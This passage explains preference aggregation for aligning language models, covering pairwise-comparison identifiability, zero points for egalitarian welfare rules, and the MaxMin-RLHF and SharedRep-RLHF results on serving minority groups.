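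Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences in their model, and the result also holds when people's answers contain Bradley–Terry noise. One graded question can also be enough. If the chooser asks whether residents strongly prefer longer hours to the present ones, half the residents of the first town say yes and none in the second do. To use this method, the chooser must be able to control the size of the difference between the options as well as its direction.

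Halpern and colleagues review other ways to get the same information, such as asking people to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to decide. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that binary questions, by forcing a choice, can also hide answers that fit neither option. An even split may then reflect lasting differences between people, these hidden answers, or both.

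Egalitarian rules also need a common zero point for utilities. Adding 10 to all of group B's utilities changes none of its comparisons, but B's utility becomes 10 under Z and 16 under Y. Group A is then the worse-off group under both options, so the worst-group rule switches from Y to Z. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. Worst-group and Nash welfare don't do this without further information or assumptions. In Ge and colleagues' model, the list of features sets the zero point.

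Setting each group's floor at its own utility under the status quo avoids the difficulty, because adding a constant to the group's utilities raises the floor and every option by the same amount. The chooser then needs to know only whether each group prefers an option to the status quo, which the chooser can learn from comparisons if the members of each group want similar things.

### MaxMin-RLHF

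An early attempt to build worst-group protection into language models was Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method estimates both the groups and what each group wants:

1. It starts with one reward model for each presumed group.
2. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits every model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle.
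3. It finds the group that the language model currently serves worst and trains the model to raise that group's expected reward, with the usual KL penalty. It then checks again which group is worst off.

The MaxMin-RLHF paper also proves that, with a single reward model, the lower bound on a group's loss rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinct. In a first test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test was more about neglect of the minority's preference than about conflict between the two groups.

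The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the users. As one group came to outnumber the other by ten to one, the single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, worse than a coin flip. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu model. These are averages over three pairs of groups:

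| Training | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF improved the win rate by 11.8 points for the smaller group and 6.7 on average compared with the single-reward model trained on a ten-to-one split between the groups, with no loss to the larger group. But the users whose choices trained its reward models appear to have been evenly divided, so the single-reward model trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. Compared with that model, the gains are 4.3 points for the smaller group and 2.9 on average. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so these smaller gains could easily be noise.

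### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before the two groups reached rough parity. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's answers, so its error bound shrinks with the square root of the group's own sample size. It gives priority to the minority, but it may be using a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

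Their remedy is to learn part of the reward from everybody. A shared layer turns each response into a few traits that people may care about, and each group has its own weights on those traits. Part of the error bound now shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, rather than of the group's share. For a minority that makes up 1% of the data, this makes that part of the bound a tenth as large, other things being equal.

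The experiments compared the methods on film reviews and grade-school math problems. In the math test, the majority mostly wanted brief answers, and the minority mostly wanted answers that guided them with questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
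| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The shared method did better than MaxMin-RLHF in every review test and in the math tests with minorities of 10% or less. With larger minorities, MaxMin-RLHF did better at math, possibly because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer only restricted what its reward model could represent. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, a sign that training on so few answers can be erratic. Even the shared method scored well below what was possible with the true rewards.

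Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next. Halving the gap multiplies that number by about 16.

The shared layer helps most when the minority cares about the same traits as everyone else but weighs them differently. In the review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and brevity also made up 30% of the minority's score. A minority may need something that nobody else cares about, such as compatibility with a screen reader. The majority's answers contain little information about a need like that, so developers would still have to ask more members of the minority.
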